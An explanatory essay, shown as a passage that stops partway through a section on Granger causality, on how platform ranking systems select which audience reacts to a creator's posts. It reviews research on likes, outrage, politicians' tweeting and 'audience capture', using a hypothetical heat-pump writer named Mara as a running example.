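# How audience feedback selected by algorithms affects what creators believe

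## How does a platform decide which reactions reach a creator?

Social platforms such as X, YouTube and TikTok carry far more posts than any user could look through. People upload about 34 million videos a day to TikTok alone (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026, *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*). Each platform therefore uses a ranking system, software that selects which posts each user sees and in what order. A creator (anyone who posts, from an ordinary user to a professional or a politician) learns how people responded to a post from audience feedback, which includes likes, shares, comments, view counts, follower changes and income. The ranking system affects this feedback by selecting who sees the post, since only those people can respond to it.

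A platform's choice of whose reactions reach a creator is called audience selection. Do reactions from a selected group change what creators publish, and do they also change what creators think?

Suppose a creator named Mara, who writes about home heating, argues in a post on X that heat pumps disappoint in old houses. X is a convenient example because the company publishes much of the code behind its main feed, For You.

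### Publication and the choice of viewers

Software classifies a post before many people see it. xAI, the AI company that builds the ranking model, describes a component that detects spam, sorts posts into categories and enforces policy (*X For You Feed Algorithm*, 2026). Aras, a developer who read the released code, also found fields for a quality score and a "slop score" (*The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*). Some labels severely limit who sees a post. X's *California Terms of Service Report* for late 2024 lists restrictions that include removing a post from the feeds, excluding it from search and confining it to the author's own profile.

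Shadow banning means reducing the visibility of a user's posts without telling the user. Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues point out in *Revealing The Secret Power* that it may limit harmful content but can also suppress dissent. X maintains in *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited* that it does not limit posts for the opinions in them. Social Media Today reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) that X began testing a download called Under the Hood in August 2026 so that users could check whether the platform was limiting their reach.

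Mara can learn only part of that from the download. Roboin Blog's *I tried X’s official shadowban checker, “Under the hood”* (2026) reproduces a real file covering 383 posts from July. Two were labeled as suspected spam, which hid them from recommendations to non-followers, but the file does not identify which two. X admits that it withholds some information to keep people from gaming the system, according to Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026). Washenko's *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (2026) reports that the company added notices about limits due to local laws in September. So Mara may learn that X limited at least one of her posts last month, but not whether it limited this one.

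The choice of viewers runs the opposite way from how she might picture it. X does not take her post and look for an audience. Each time a user opens For You, the software gathers candidate posts for that user, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of X. To search the rest of X, it turns the user's past behaviour into one list of numbers and each post into another, then retrieves the posts whose lists match the user's most closely (those with the largest dot product). It drops duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A larger model then estimates the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions on each remaining post. Liking, replying, reposting and following the author are among them, and so are pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The score is a weighted sum:

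score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Welcome actions have positive weights and unwelcome ones negative weights. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of an author who appears repeatedly, the highest-scoring posts make up the feed. Mara's audience results from many of these separate calculations, none of which is designed to find her an audience.

X published working values for the weights in August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). By December a like counted 0.708 and "not interested" counted −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest code by Mick, an X user. Suppose the model gives one user a 10% chance of liking Mara's post and a 0.1% chance of pressing "not interested". Those two terms add up to 0.0708 − 0.0557, which is slightly above zero. A second user has the same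 chance of liking the post but a 0.2% chance of pressing "not interested", so the sum is 0.0708 − 0.1114, which is below zero. On these terms alone, the first user is likely to see the post and the second is unlikely to. People who would have pressed "not interested" therefore tend never to receive the post, and Mara gets no reaction from them. Hostile repliers aren't filtered out in the same way, because the 15 actions include "reply" without separating angry replies from friendly ones.

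The weights also change. Mick puts "not interested" at −43.2 in August, so the same post could have reached a somewhat different audience then than four months earlier. Mick also describes a trial for accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers. X shows some of their new posts to strangers, at around the sixteenth place in the strangers' feeds, within a post's first two hours or 200 views. Early likes determine which posts are shown this way, so a handful of people can influence who else gets to react.

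X ranks posts with a model whose design comes from Grok-1, an xAI language model. The ranking model works from records of users' behaviour and produces probabilities rather than text. Social Media Today reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, described the feed as "purely AI" from November 2025 on. Separate checks built on Grok judge the posts themselves. One of them labels posts that fish for replies, and X says such posts get no credit for the replies the model predicts. Mick could not confirm that this penalty is in effect, because one switch is missing from the public code.

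YouTube and TikTok also use central recommendation algorithms to choose who sees a video, and Chen and colleagues note that recommended videos are even more prominent on TikTok than on Instagram. A TikTok creator's follower list is therefore a poor guide to who will see the next video. Their paper also suggests that exposure depends on more than what viewers enjoy. In their model, a creator with ability θ who spends effort e makes something of quality θe and gets u(X) − e in return, where X is the attention received and u(X) is its value to the creator, so attention is the reward for effort. A platform that wants the most advertising revenue will show some viewers posts that are not worth their time, because the exposure keeps an able creator working and other viewers benefit. Creators of low ability get no recommendations. This is theory, with no platform's data behind it, but if it is roughly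 right, a view count partly reflects how much exposure the platform gives a creator to keep them working.

### Reactions, comments and figures

A post's position in a feed affects how people respond to it. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Reddit's r/popular, a feed that orders posts identically for everyone. The researchers recorded its top 100 posts every two minutes for about eleven months in 2022 and 2023, and analysed 10,000 of them. A post with twice as many comments as another had about 92% higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. Activity dropped sharply below rank 80. Posts at the top also drew a larger share of comments that were toxic or that moderators had removed.

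These are correlations. Oddly, a higher net vote score went with lower odds of staying near the top, which the researchers suspect reflects some influence they did not observe. Still, the pattern is a reason to be wary of judging opinion from comments. A creator whose post climbs and whose comments turn nasty may conclude that the argument angered people, when the post's higher position may have attracted more hostile commenters. X's model also uses less visible negative reactions, such as mutes and "not interested", as signals, but X does not notify the author of either.

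Replies are then sorted separately. X's code includes a Grok-based scorer that rates each reply from 0 to 3, taking the surrounding conversation into account, though Aras could not tell where the product uses the score. X also lists moving a post down among the replies as one of its penalties. Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* that in July 2026 the company also began to favour replies from people the reader follows. If this order applies when Mara opens her own thread, the first replies she sees come from people she follows.

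YouTube creators do some of the sorting themselves. They can hide users, block words and, according to YouTube's *Creator updates*, restrict comments on a video to subscribers, optionally with a minimum subscription time. The platform can also use creators' choices in its own selection. YouTube's *Review & reply to comments* describes a weekly "Community spotlight" of highly engaged viewers, chosen partly by how many hearts the creator has given them. A creator who hearts agreeable comments may well see mostly agreeable viewers there.

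YouTube also uses AI to summarise comments for creators. A "Get Summary" button in the mobile version of YouTube Studio, the app where creators manage their channels, describes how viewers responded and highlights feedback for future videos. Another feature shows viewers the main topics of a large comment section. Google's models group those comments without human review, using only themes with enough comments and excluding comments that are held for review or contain blocked words. Since June 2026, creators have been able to search comments by subject and intent instead of exact words, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's new AI comment search understands what creators mean* (2026). StreamingMeme's *YouTube Studio adds Ask Studio for channel analysis* reports that an assistant called Ask Studio summarises comments, suggests video ideas and gives feedback on unpublished videos.

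The creator sees a set of totals, some comments in a certain order and perhaps a paragraph written by a model. None of this shows how people who never received the post would have reacted. A low count could mean that viewers disliked the post or that few people received it.

### What Mara says, what she believes and what she thinks her audience wants

Suppose the heat pump post does three times as well as Mara's usual work, and she publishes twenty more like it over the next year. Her expression, which is what she says in public, sincerely or not, has changed. Her private belief is what she would say anonymously, with nothing to gain. She may still believe that heat pumps suit most houses and struggle in some old ones. Her perceived audience opinion is what she thinks her readers believe and want, and she may now think that most of them hate heat pumps.

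The twenty posts do not show that she has changed her mind. She may have come to think worse of heat pumps, but she may also be writing for the income or trying to please a majority of readers that does not exist. Or she may have held both opinions all along and now post the popular one more often, in which case every post is sincere. Since all of these would produce the same timeline, a researcher has to ask her privately what she believes, before and after, and ask separately what she thinks her readers want. A creator may also privately change her mind but keep publishing her old opinion because it pays.

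Her idea of her audience is especially exposed to audience selection. Say that 30% of the people who might read her dislike heat pumps. The ranking system expects more replies from them, and of the 1,000 people who receive the post, 600 are critics. If 5% of the critics comment and 2% of the others do, Mara gets 30 hostile comments about heat pumps and 8 friendly ones. Nearly four-fifths of what she reads comes from a view that three in ten hold. (The figures are invented, but nothing in them requires a fake comment or a dishonest one.)

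### Learning from reward

Creators could come to follow their feedback without any theory of the audience at all, through reward learning: they repeat what brought better results than expected and drop what brought worse. The simplest rule for this, standard in psychology and in machine learning, is

V ← V + a(R − V)

V is the reward a person expects from an action, R is the reward they get, and the learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the expectation. Suppose Mara expects 200 likes from a critical post and gets 600, with a learning rate of 0.1. The surprise, R − V, is 400, and a tenth of that is 40, so her new expectation is 240. If she expects 250 likes from a balanced post, she still prefers balanced posts. A second critical post with 600 likes raises her expectation to 276, so she now prefers critical posts. A gradual drift of this kind towards whatever the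 existing audience rewards is called audience capture.

The equation has no term for the creator's opinion of heat pumps. V is her expectation about likes, so it can rise for years without that opinion changing. The rule therefore predicts a change in what she expresses. Concluding that her private beliefs also change would require some further process, and evidence for it.

R depends on the audience the platform selects. If X had shown Mara's first critical post to fewer people and it had got 150 likes, her expectation would have fallen from 200 to 195. She would have learned to expect fewer likes instead of more, even though the post and her readers' opinions were the same. A system that controlled distribution might therefore be able to steer her deliberately.

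Creators know that distribution matters, and many try to learn how it works. *Learning the algorithm* (Urban, 2026) analysed 179 YouTube videos about the platform's algorithm and found that they treat visibility as something a disciplined creator can optimise. Urban argues that creators can interpret their metrics but cannot reliably control the results, because the system is probabilistic, has several goals and keeps changing. Creators still take responsibility for the results. They treat R in the rule as a verdict on the post, although it also depends on who received the post.

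## Do likes and comments change what people post?

Randomised experiments on real platforms show that audience feedback changes how much people post. The evidence that it changes what they post is weaker, and comes mostly from tracking people over time and from experiments on mock social networks.

### How much people post

If likes work as a reward, people should post sooner when likes are plentiful. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, drawing on experiments in which animals press a lever for food. When each press brings more food, an animal misses out on more by waiting. But pressing again at once takes effort, so the best gap between presses balances the two, and it shrinks as the average reward rises. The researchers combined this trade-off with reward learning, so that getting more or fewer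 likes than expected changes how long a person waits before posting again.

They fitted the model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums, about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. The model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which likes made no difference. When a user's estimated reward was high, the gap before the next Instagram post was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter. On the forums, it was 8% to 18% shorter.

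That is still a correlation. Someone on holiday may take better pictures and also post more of them, so likes and posting would rise together without either causing the other. The team therefore also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes on a mock social network for 25 minutes, as often as they wanted. The researchers gave each post between 0 and 9 fake likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other, and half of the participants got the higher range first. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they received fewer likes. The likes caused that difference, although posting memes for 25 minutes is very different from writing about home heating for a year. Participants with more Instagram followers responded less to the change in likes.

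In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) found much larger changes on real platforms. Srinivasan searched two billion Reddit posts for each author's first hit, meaning a post with at least 21 upvotes (Reddit's version of likes), which put it in the top fifth. Srinivasan then compared the change in these authors' output over the next month with the change in other authors' output after an ordinary post. Authors with a hit went from about one post a month to about three, an increase of 183%. Among nine thousand TikTok creators, the increase was 190%. The size of the hit hardly mattered, since 500 upvotes had about the same effect as 50.

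People do not go viral at random, however. Someone newly enthusiastic about a forum may post more and also write a better post in the same week. Srinivasan argues that improving skill would raise output gradually, whereas output jumped the day after a post went viral and then faded. But a burst of enthusiasm would fade too, and output had already risen slightly in the two days before the post went viral. On TikTok, success can also bring money and status, so attention may be only part of the reward.

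Srinivasan therefore also ran an experiment. Around a thousand bot accounts left three or six short, positive comments, written by the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, on randomly chosen Reddit posts. Users who received three comments posted about 15% more in the following week. Six comments had no effect, which is surprising if attention is a reward. Other users downvoted the comments and accused the accounts of being bots more often in the six-comment group, and users whose bot comments were well received posted more than those whose bot comments were badly received. The poor reception may explain why six comments had no effect, but Srinivasan arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and the comments' reception was not randomly assigned.

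Reddit banned so many of the bots that Srinivasan dropped a planned test of upvotes and used a much smaller sample than the preregistration (a plan filed in advance) had specified. Srinivasan also avoided news and politics, using only forums for things like cat pictures and idle questions. People arguing for an opinion might respond differently.

The experiment that comes closest to audience selection took place on Twitter, now X, in September 2021. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) describe it in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* Twitter randomly chose 1.6 million users and, for about two weeks, multiplied the ranking scores of their tweets by 16 so that more people saw them. It left the scores unchanged for another 3.2 million users. Users could not see how many people their tweets reached, only the likes, retweets and replies they received.

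The boosted users received 724 reactions on average, against 269 for the others. The median was eight in both groups, so most of the extra reactions went to a minority. In the two weeks after the boost ended, boosted users spent about 1% more time on Twitter, or six minutes on top of nearly ten hours. They also tweeted more. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimate about one extra tweet for every 24 extra reactions.

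Most users barely changed their behaviour, spending an average of about 8 more seconds on Twitter for each extra reaction, but the most responsive 1% spent more than two minutes. This group tended to have older accounts and more followers, and no longer used Twitter as regularly. These figures depend heavily on the statistical method, since a simpler calculation from the same data gives an average of less than one second. The researchers also could not entirely rule out that the boost worked partly by bringing people new followers. In either case, Twitter changed people's later behaviour by changing who saw their posts.

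### Is attention like a wage?

Srinivasan interprets the Reddit and TikTok results as a labour supply curve, with attention as the wage and posts as the work. The curve is steep at first and then flat, because the first few upvotes motivate people far more than the next few hundred. Like the model by Chen and colleagues, Srinivasan's model implies that a platform should show users some posts they will not enjoy, so that the people who made them keep posting.

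Munger, in *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*, objects to treating attention as ordinary economic demand. When the price of bread rises, people buy less, which holds the price down. When a post collects likes, however, the ranking system shows it to more people at almost no cost, and the visible count makes more people want to see it. Supply and demand rise together until they reach an outside limit, such as the number of people online or the age of the news. Munger also argues that a post, unlike a dollar, is not a stable unit. A figure like 183% could change whenever a platform or its users change, and Munger calls such numbers "essentially meaningless".

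Munger does not dispute that attention makes people post more, only how much more, and the other estimates support Munger's doubts. A hit on Reddit raised output by 183%, and three comments raised it by 15%. Srinivasan reports that Eckles and colleagues (2016) found that 10% more feedback on Facebook led to 0.7% more posts. These results are compatible because they concern different amounts of attention on different sites, but nobody could have predicted one from another, so the direction of the effect is much safer to rely on than its size.

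The loop can turn readers' slight preference for one of a creator's posts into a large gap in likes. Mara's critical post could get three times as many likes as her balanced post even if readers preferred it only slightly.

### What people post

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) measured moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. The researchers defined outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish, and trained software to recognise it from 26,000 labelled tweets. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 US Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane in 2017.

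When the likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. This estimate adjusts for how often the person tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week and how well their other tweets had done. Reward learning predicts that outrage will rise after it earns more feedback than the previous week's average and fall after it earns less. The researchers found the rise, but they found the fall only among the Kavanaugh users. They suggest this is because missing likes are harder to notice than likes.

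The news could explain some of this effect. A scandal that runs for several days can bring someone likes on Monday and give them more to be angry about on Tuesday. The result held when the researchers allowed for events that affected everyone on a given day, but that adjustment could miss a scandal that matters only to some users. It is also unclear how much the effect builds up. Brady and colleagues point out that a small effect can grow over time, but they also found that it was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, so adding up 2% or 3% a day would exaggerate the long-term effect.

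People also copy those around them, which the researchers call norm learning. A newcomer whose feed is full of furious tweets may write one before getting a single like. On Twitter, norm learning is hard to separate from reward learning, because the people who set the example are often the ones who give the likes. The researchers found that users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after allowing for the users' own ideology, but this may be because angry people choose to follow extreme accounts.

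An experiment with 120 people on a simulated Twitter separated what people learn from seeing others' tweets from what they learn from likes on their own. Each participant first scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network. For one group, nine of the 12 expressed outrage, and those nine showed more likes than the rest. For the other group, all 12 were neutral. Everyone then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice received. Outrage earned more likes on average in both groups.

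Participants made their first choice before getting any feedback, so a difference between the groups at that point had to come from what they had just read. On that choice, the odds were about 5 to 1 in favour of outrage in the group that had seen outrage, and about 1.7 to 1 against it in the neutral group. Later changes could come from the likes, and both groups chose outrage more often as the likes came in. The group that had seen outrage changed more slowly, perhaps because its members had already guessed what people in the network liked.

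In a second version with another 120 people, participants in the neutral group got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose them. People can therefore learn restraint as well as anger from likes, depending on which the audience rewards.

The setting was artificial because the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes and had them choose between tweets that other people had written. The experiments show that people who are trying to please an audience quickly learn what it rewards, but they are less informative about someone like Mara, who may also care about being right. Still, a ranking system affects both kinds of learning, since it selects which posts a person reads and who sees that person's posts.

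Politicians have a stronger reason than most people to please an audience. *How Politicians Learn from Citizens' Feedback* (Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens, 2023) tests whether legislators tweeted more about gender issues after earlier tweets on the subject had done well. The study uses 1.5 million tweets posted by 1,265 members of Spain's national and regional parliaments between July 2016 and March 2019, and a language model to identify those about gender issues.

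They assumed that each legislator keeps a running estimate of how popular an issue is and updates it with the same learning rule as Mara. The reward is a tweet's retweet count relative to that legislator's usual count. A learning rate of about 0.07 fit the data best.

Comparing legislators with one another would be misleading, because someone who cares about equality may write about it often and also attract followers who like reading about it. The researchers therefore used fixed effects, which in practice give every politician and every month a separate baseline. The politician baselines account for whatever stays constant about each person, such as party, region and long-standing interests, and the month baselines account for whatever affects everyone at once, such as International Women's Day in March. The researchers could then test whether politicians whose gender tweets had been outperforming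 their other tweets went on to write more about gender than was normal for them and for that month.

On average, they do. When the estimated popularity of gender issues relative to other issues rose by one standard deviation of a politician's usual feedback, the politician's attention to gender rose by 7.7%. That came to about one percentage point for women, who devoted 11.2% of their tweets to gender, and a quarter of a point for men, who devoted 3.4%. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced each politician's feedback with that of another politician of the same sex in the same month, so a general change of mood on Twitter is an unlikely explanation. But fixed effects cannot remove a sudden change in one person's circumstances. For example, a legislator who becomes the party's spokesperson on equality might get more retweets on the subject and write about it more, without either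 causing the other.

Schöll and colleagues also found that women gained more from tweeting about gender than men did, although the women's tweets were no more engaging in themselves. The same Twitter user was 9% less likely to retweet a tweet on gender if a man had written it. A male and a female legislator who start out equally interested in gender could therefore end up talking about different things.

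The researchers measured legislators' attention to an issue but not their positions on it. A legislator who tweets more about gender may be arguing for quotas or against them. The researchers expect the same logic to apply to positions but did not test that.

*Incivility is rising among American politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) examined all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009. The researchers used software that scores text from 0 to 100 by how likely a reader is to find it rude or disrespectful, according to the British Psychological Society. Incivility rose by 23% in a decade. Uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets, and the more they got, the more uncivil the politicians' later tweets were. The researchers attribute part of the rise to this feedback.

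This evidence is observational, and politics became angrier over the decade, which could explain both the rude tweets and their popularity. The likes also may not have meant approval. Newswise's *American politicians have become less civil on Twitter over time* quotes one of the researchers as saying that uncivil tweets probably get likes because people retweet them so much that far more users see them. Matthew Feinberg, another member of the team, writes for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that people find politicians' incivility distasteful and do not want to hear more from those politicians. A politician who judges by the number of likes could easily come to believe that voters like incivility.

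### Downvotes and silence

In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014), Cheng and colleagues found that people posted 30% more often after negative feedback than before it, although the logic of reward suggests they should post less. They posted 20% more often after positive feedback and 15% less often after none. Their posts also got worse after negative feedback, while praise did not noticeably improve their writing. Cheng and colleagues do not think flame wars can explain this, because the changes lasted much longer than a quarrel does. But the people they compared had attracted different reactions, so they may also have differed in other ways.

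They suggest that a community might do best to ignore bad posts. A ranking system can get a post ignored without anyone's agreement by showing it to very few people. If their figures are right, hiding Mara's posts would discourage her more than showing them to critics would.

More recently, Deolankar, Fong and Sriram studied how Reddit users respond to losing karma, the site's public reputation score. Dolan (2026) describes their work in *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* A fall from 101 to 99 looks worse than a fall from 102 to 100, although both are two points. The researchers compared users on either side of such round numbers to estimate the effect of noticing a loss among people who had lost the same amount. They followed 17,525 users for 61 days. Those with the more noticeable loss posted more until their karma had recovered, and they did not leave the communities that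 had downvoted them.

The same researchers also found that when a strongly worded comment's score fell below zero, its author tended to write more mildly the next time the topic came up. They compared these comments with others by the same user that had lost points without falling below zero. They found no matching effect of positive feedback, according to the University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension*. Some of the softening may have nothing to do with votes, because an unusually heated comment is likely to be followed by a calmer one anyway. The finding also covers only people who returned to the topic, and the researchers leave open whether it would hold for politics or religion.

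Downvoted users posted more in both studies. Cheng and colleagues found that these users' posts got worse, and the Reddit researchers found that they got milder. Both can be true, since a comment can be mild and still be bad. In *Fewer Reviews but Better Content*, Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2026) studied a restaurant review platform that removed its downvote button. People then wrote fewer but better reviews, which fits the pattern Cheng and colleagues found.

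### Which effects are causal?

The causal evidence is strongest for how much people post. In experiments that randomly varied likes on a mock network, comments on Reddit, feedback on Facebook and reach on Twitter, more attention led to more posting, except in the six-comment group on Reddit. The comparisons of viral posts and karma scores come close to an experiment but depend on assumptions that could be wrong. The only randomised evidence on what people post comes from the two simulated Twitter experiments. The results on outrage, gender issues and incivility from real accounts are correlations, some carefully adjusted.

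None of these researchers directly measured what people privately believed or what they thought their audience's opinions were. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the expression of outrage and could not tell whether people felt it. The Spanish model includes an estimate of how popular a legislator thinks an issue is, but the researchers inferred it from retweets rather than asking the legislators.

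## Do political creators drift towards their audiences?

Some political creators have clearly moved in the direction their audiences wanted, but it is much harder to show that the audiences caused this. The experiments on likes lasted from 25 minutes to a few weeks, while audience capture would take months or years. Most of the evidence for audience capture comes from individual stories and from studies that follow channels and viewers over time.

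Jurg, Tuters and Picone (2024) note in *Alex, DO NOT BACKPEDAL ON SANDY HOOK!* that media scholars once used "audience capture" for the ways a broadcaster measures and keeps an audience. The term now means nearly the opposite, that the audience captures the broadcaster. Eric Weinstein, a mathematician active in the online culture wars, claims to have coined it in this sense. Rebecca Lewis suggested something similar about right-wing YouTubers in *Alternative Influence*, a 2018 Data & Society report.

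Audience capture has since become a common accusation. On its page *Tucker and Jon Stewart Are Running the Same Grift* (2026), the conservative media organisation PragerU calls it the "defining illness" of new media and blames hosts on the left and the right. The accusation is hard to refute because a host who had honestly changed their mind would look the same from outside.

### The best-known cases

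In *The Perils of Audience Capture*, Gurwinder describes Nicholas Perry, who began posting videos in 2016 as a vegan violinist and had few viewers. A year later Perry gave up veganism, citing his health, and started filming himself eating while he talked to the camera. These videos attracted an audience. Commenters dared him to eat as much as he could, and he set himself bigger and bigger challenges. As Nikocado Avocado, he gained over six million subscribers across six channels.

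Gurwinder thinks this was more than a business decision. In his account, people form an identity partly by imagining how others see them, and for a creator those others are strangers who respond most to outlandish behaviour. The creator gradually and unknowingly replaces their own identity with one that suits the audience. Perry's videos can't confirm this, because he could have made the same videos whether he had become the character or was playing him for money. He also gave up veganism before he had a large audience, so that first change needs another explanation.

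Gurwinder's main political example is Louise Mensch, a journalist and former Conservative politician in Britain. In 2016 she published a story about Donald Trump's alleged ties to Russia, which went viral and brought her a large anti-Trump following. Her theories then became more speculative, including one that Vladimir Putin had arranged the killing of Andrew Breitbart, the founder of Breitbart News. Gurwinder infers that she kept going because she felt responsible to her new followers. But she could also have done so because she already suspected a conspiracy and took the first story's success as a sign that she was right.

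Dave Rubin, the host of *The Rubin Report* on YouTube, is probably the most debated case. Sam Harris, a former associate, argued that Rubin's audience was capturing him because he feared offending right-wing viewers. Quillette's *All About Dave* (2022) describes an interview in which Rubin appeared to be sitting in front of a bookshelf but was in a black room, with a screen behind him showing his old studio. This is a good reason not to take a broadcast at face value, but it doesn't show that his opinions are insincere.

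In *Audience Capture*, Jurg, Tuters and colleagues (2024) set out to examine Rubin's case by comparing the titles and transcripts of his videos with the comments under them. Their abstract describes the comparison but doesn't report a result. The comparison could show whether the comments or the videos changed first. Even if the comments changed first, the earlier commenters may not have changed their minds, because YouTube may have begun showing the videos to different people or the old viewers may have left.

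The study of Alex Jones, an American conspiracy theorist, shows in more detail how an audience tried to stop a creator from changing his position. Jones had spent years falsely claiming that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School was a hoax. As the legal and financial risk grew, he covered the subject less, and in a television interview in June 2017 he partly took the claim back. Jurg, Tuters and Picone searched 1.8 million comments on his YouTube channel from that year and found fans calling him a "sell-out" and a "shill". Some had spent many hours researching the supposed hoax themselves and felt that he had discarded their work.

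The researchers did not measure whether this pressure changed what Jones broadcast. He had backed away from the claim despite having an audience that wanted it, so other pressures were evidently stronger then. The angry fans were also few, and the 1,423 comments about Sandy Hook that the researchers read closely were fewer than one in a thousand of all the comments. A creator who judged the audience by its most insistent members could badly overestimate how many others agreed.

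These people became examples because their behaviour was striking. There are thousands of political channels, and people don't usually write essays about hosts who ignore the comments and carry on as before. The stories show what audience capture might look like, but we can't tell from them how common it is.

### What else could look like capture?

Suppose Mara's posts about heat pumps become harsher over two years, and her readers become more hostile to heat pumps over the same period. At least four things other than a slow change of identity could explain this.

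A creator who moves towards her audience's views may have been persuaded by good arguments. If some of her readers are heating engineers who send her repair records, she could study the records and sincerely change her mind. Her audience would then have influenced her private belief by giving her evidence rather than approval.

She may instead be pandering, posting harshly because it pays better while still thinking heat pumps suit most houses. This counts as audience capture in the sense used here, because the audience's rewards have changed what she posts. It differs from the unknowing change of identity that Gurwinder describes, and she could stop pretending if the money stopped.

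Political channels can become more extreme on average without any creator changing. Imagine ten channels about home heating, scored from 0 (mild) to 10 (extreme), with five at 2 and five at 6. The average is 4. If three of the mild channels close and three new ones open at 8, the average rises to 5.8, although none of the surviving channels has changed. *Pressing Play on Politics* (Munger, Bisbee and colleagues, 2025) found that new English-language political channels have joined YouTube at a roughly constant rate since 2008, and that attention is very unequally divided among them. The videos people watch could therefore become more extreme even without any channels closing, if viewers moved from mild channels to extreme ones.

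Finally, events may change everyone's views. After a freezing winter and a jump in electricity prices, Mara, her readers and people who have never posted anything might all think worse of heat pumps.

Following the same creators over time rules out replacement as an explanation, and comparing creators who face the same news but have different audiences helps rule out events. The study of Spanish legislators' response to retweets used both methods, but it measured only which subjects the legislators raised. Neither method can distinguish pandering from a real change of mind, which requires asking creators about their views in private.

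Some apparent drift may not involve a change of opinion. *From Punchlines to Politics* (2025) describes how *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a podcast with roots in comedy, became politically important. A host can start discussing politics on air without changing their political views.

### Munger's case that demand creates supply

In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) argues that researchers have worried too much about how YouTube's recommendations affect viewers and too little about how viewers affect the people who make the videos. Munger summarises this thesis as "demand creates its own supply". Scholars in the broadcast era mostly studied how producers influenced consumers, but Munger thinks how consumers influence producers through feedback now deserves as much attention.

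Automatic measurement is crucial to how audiences influence creators on YouTube. Newspapers and television stations spent a century trying to find out who their audiences were and what they liked. YouTube automatically counts views, likes and comments and shows the results to every creator, who can hardly avoid them. Creators adapt their videos to these numbers, the new videos attract and influence viewers, and their responses produce the next set of numbers. Munger concludes that YouTubers are less "Creators" than "Creations", and describes radicalisation on YouTube as audiences and creators radicalising each other through this accelerated loop.

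If that is right, creators who depend most directly on their viewers should respond most. So Munger sorts political channels into those affiliated with a larger media organisation and those run by independent YouTubers, who build close personal followings. Independent YouTubers have fewer concerns competing with the view count than employed journalists, who have an editor, a salary and colleagues to impress. Munger cites an ethnography of *The New York Times* in which veteran reporters competed to get their names on the front page of the print edition rather than to be shared online.

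Over fifteen years of data, the two kinds of channel differ in their audience figures, as the theory predicts. But people who choose to go independent may already be more outspoken, and their viewers may want something different from what CNN's viewers want. Munger deliberately offers description instead of a causal test, because creators and audiences influence each other and researchers first need to know what is on the platform. The thesis is plausible and fits the experiments in which people learned what to post from likes. But YouTube measures demand among the people its ranking system has reached, so that system partly determines the numbers that creators adapt to.

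### Which comes first, angry videos or angry viewing?

Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation*, tried to find out which way the influence runs. They surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, asking each person about two of five issues: race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change. Respondents said whether they would support a group that broke the law or used violence for their side. In this study, "more extreme" therefore means more willing to support such a group, so someone could become more extreme without moving left or right.

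The researchers took the larger of each person's two changes and labelled people "more extreme" if it exceeded about 1.45 points on a seven-point scale, which was one standard deviation above the average. They excluded anyone who had watched fewer than 50 YouTube videos in the year, which left 52 people in this group and 286 whose change was within one standard deviation of the average. Taking the larger change exaggerates movement. It averaged 0.47 points, while the average change on any single issue was between 0.06 and 0.13. Some of the 52 may have given an unusually mild answer in 2021 or an unusually strong one in 2022.

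Software counted words in the videos' titles and transcripts associated with anger, grievance, power, negative sentiment, in-groups, and out-groups. The 52 who became more extreme over the year watched videos with 6.8% more anger and 13% more grievance than the others did. Oddly, the levels of both in the videos they watched fell during that year.

The researchers then identified 34 channels that the 52 watched unusually heavily. Those who watched one of these channels at all watched over 1.5 times as many of its videos as they did for a typical channel. The 34 channels' videos contained 39.8% more anger than those of channels the group watched less than expected. But 70% of the heavily watched channels were news channels, compared with 34% of the comparison channels, which included *The Kelly Clarkson Show*. Part of the difference is that news is angrier than entertainment.

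To see which came first, Chandio and Nithyanand used a method called Granger causality. It tests whether the past of one series helps to predict another, beyond what the second series' own past already predicts. For anger, the equation is

Pₜ = a₁Pₜ₋₁ + … + aₖPₜ₋ₖ + b₁Vₜ₋₁ + … + bₖVₜ₋ₖ + error

Pₜ is the average anger in the videos that the channels published on day t, Vₜ is the anger in what the group watched that day, and k is the number of past days the model includes. If adding the V terms reduces the error by more than chance would, past viewing predicts production. Swapping P and V tests whether past production predicts viewing. To avoid counting the same video in both series, the researchers removed from the production series any video that group members had watched.

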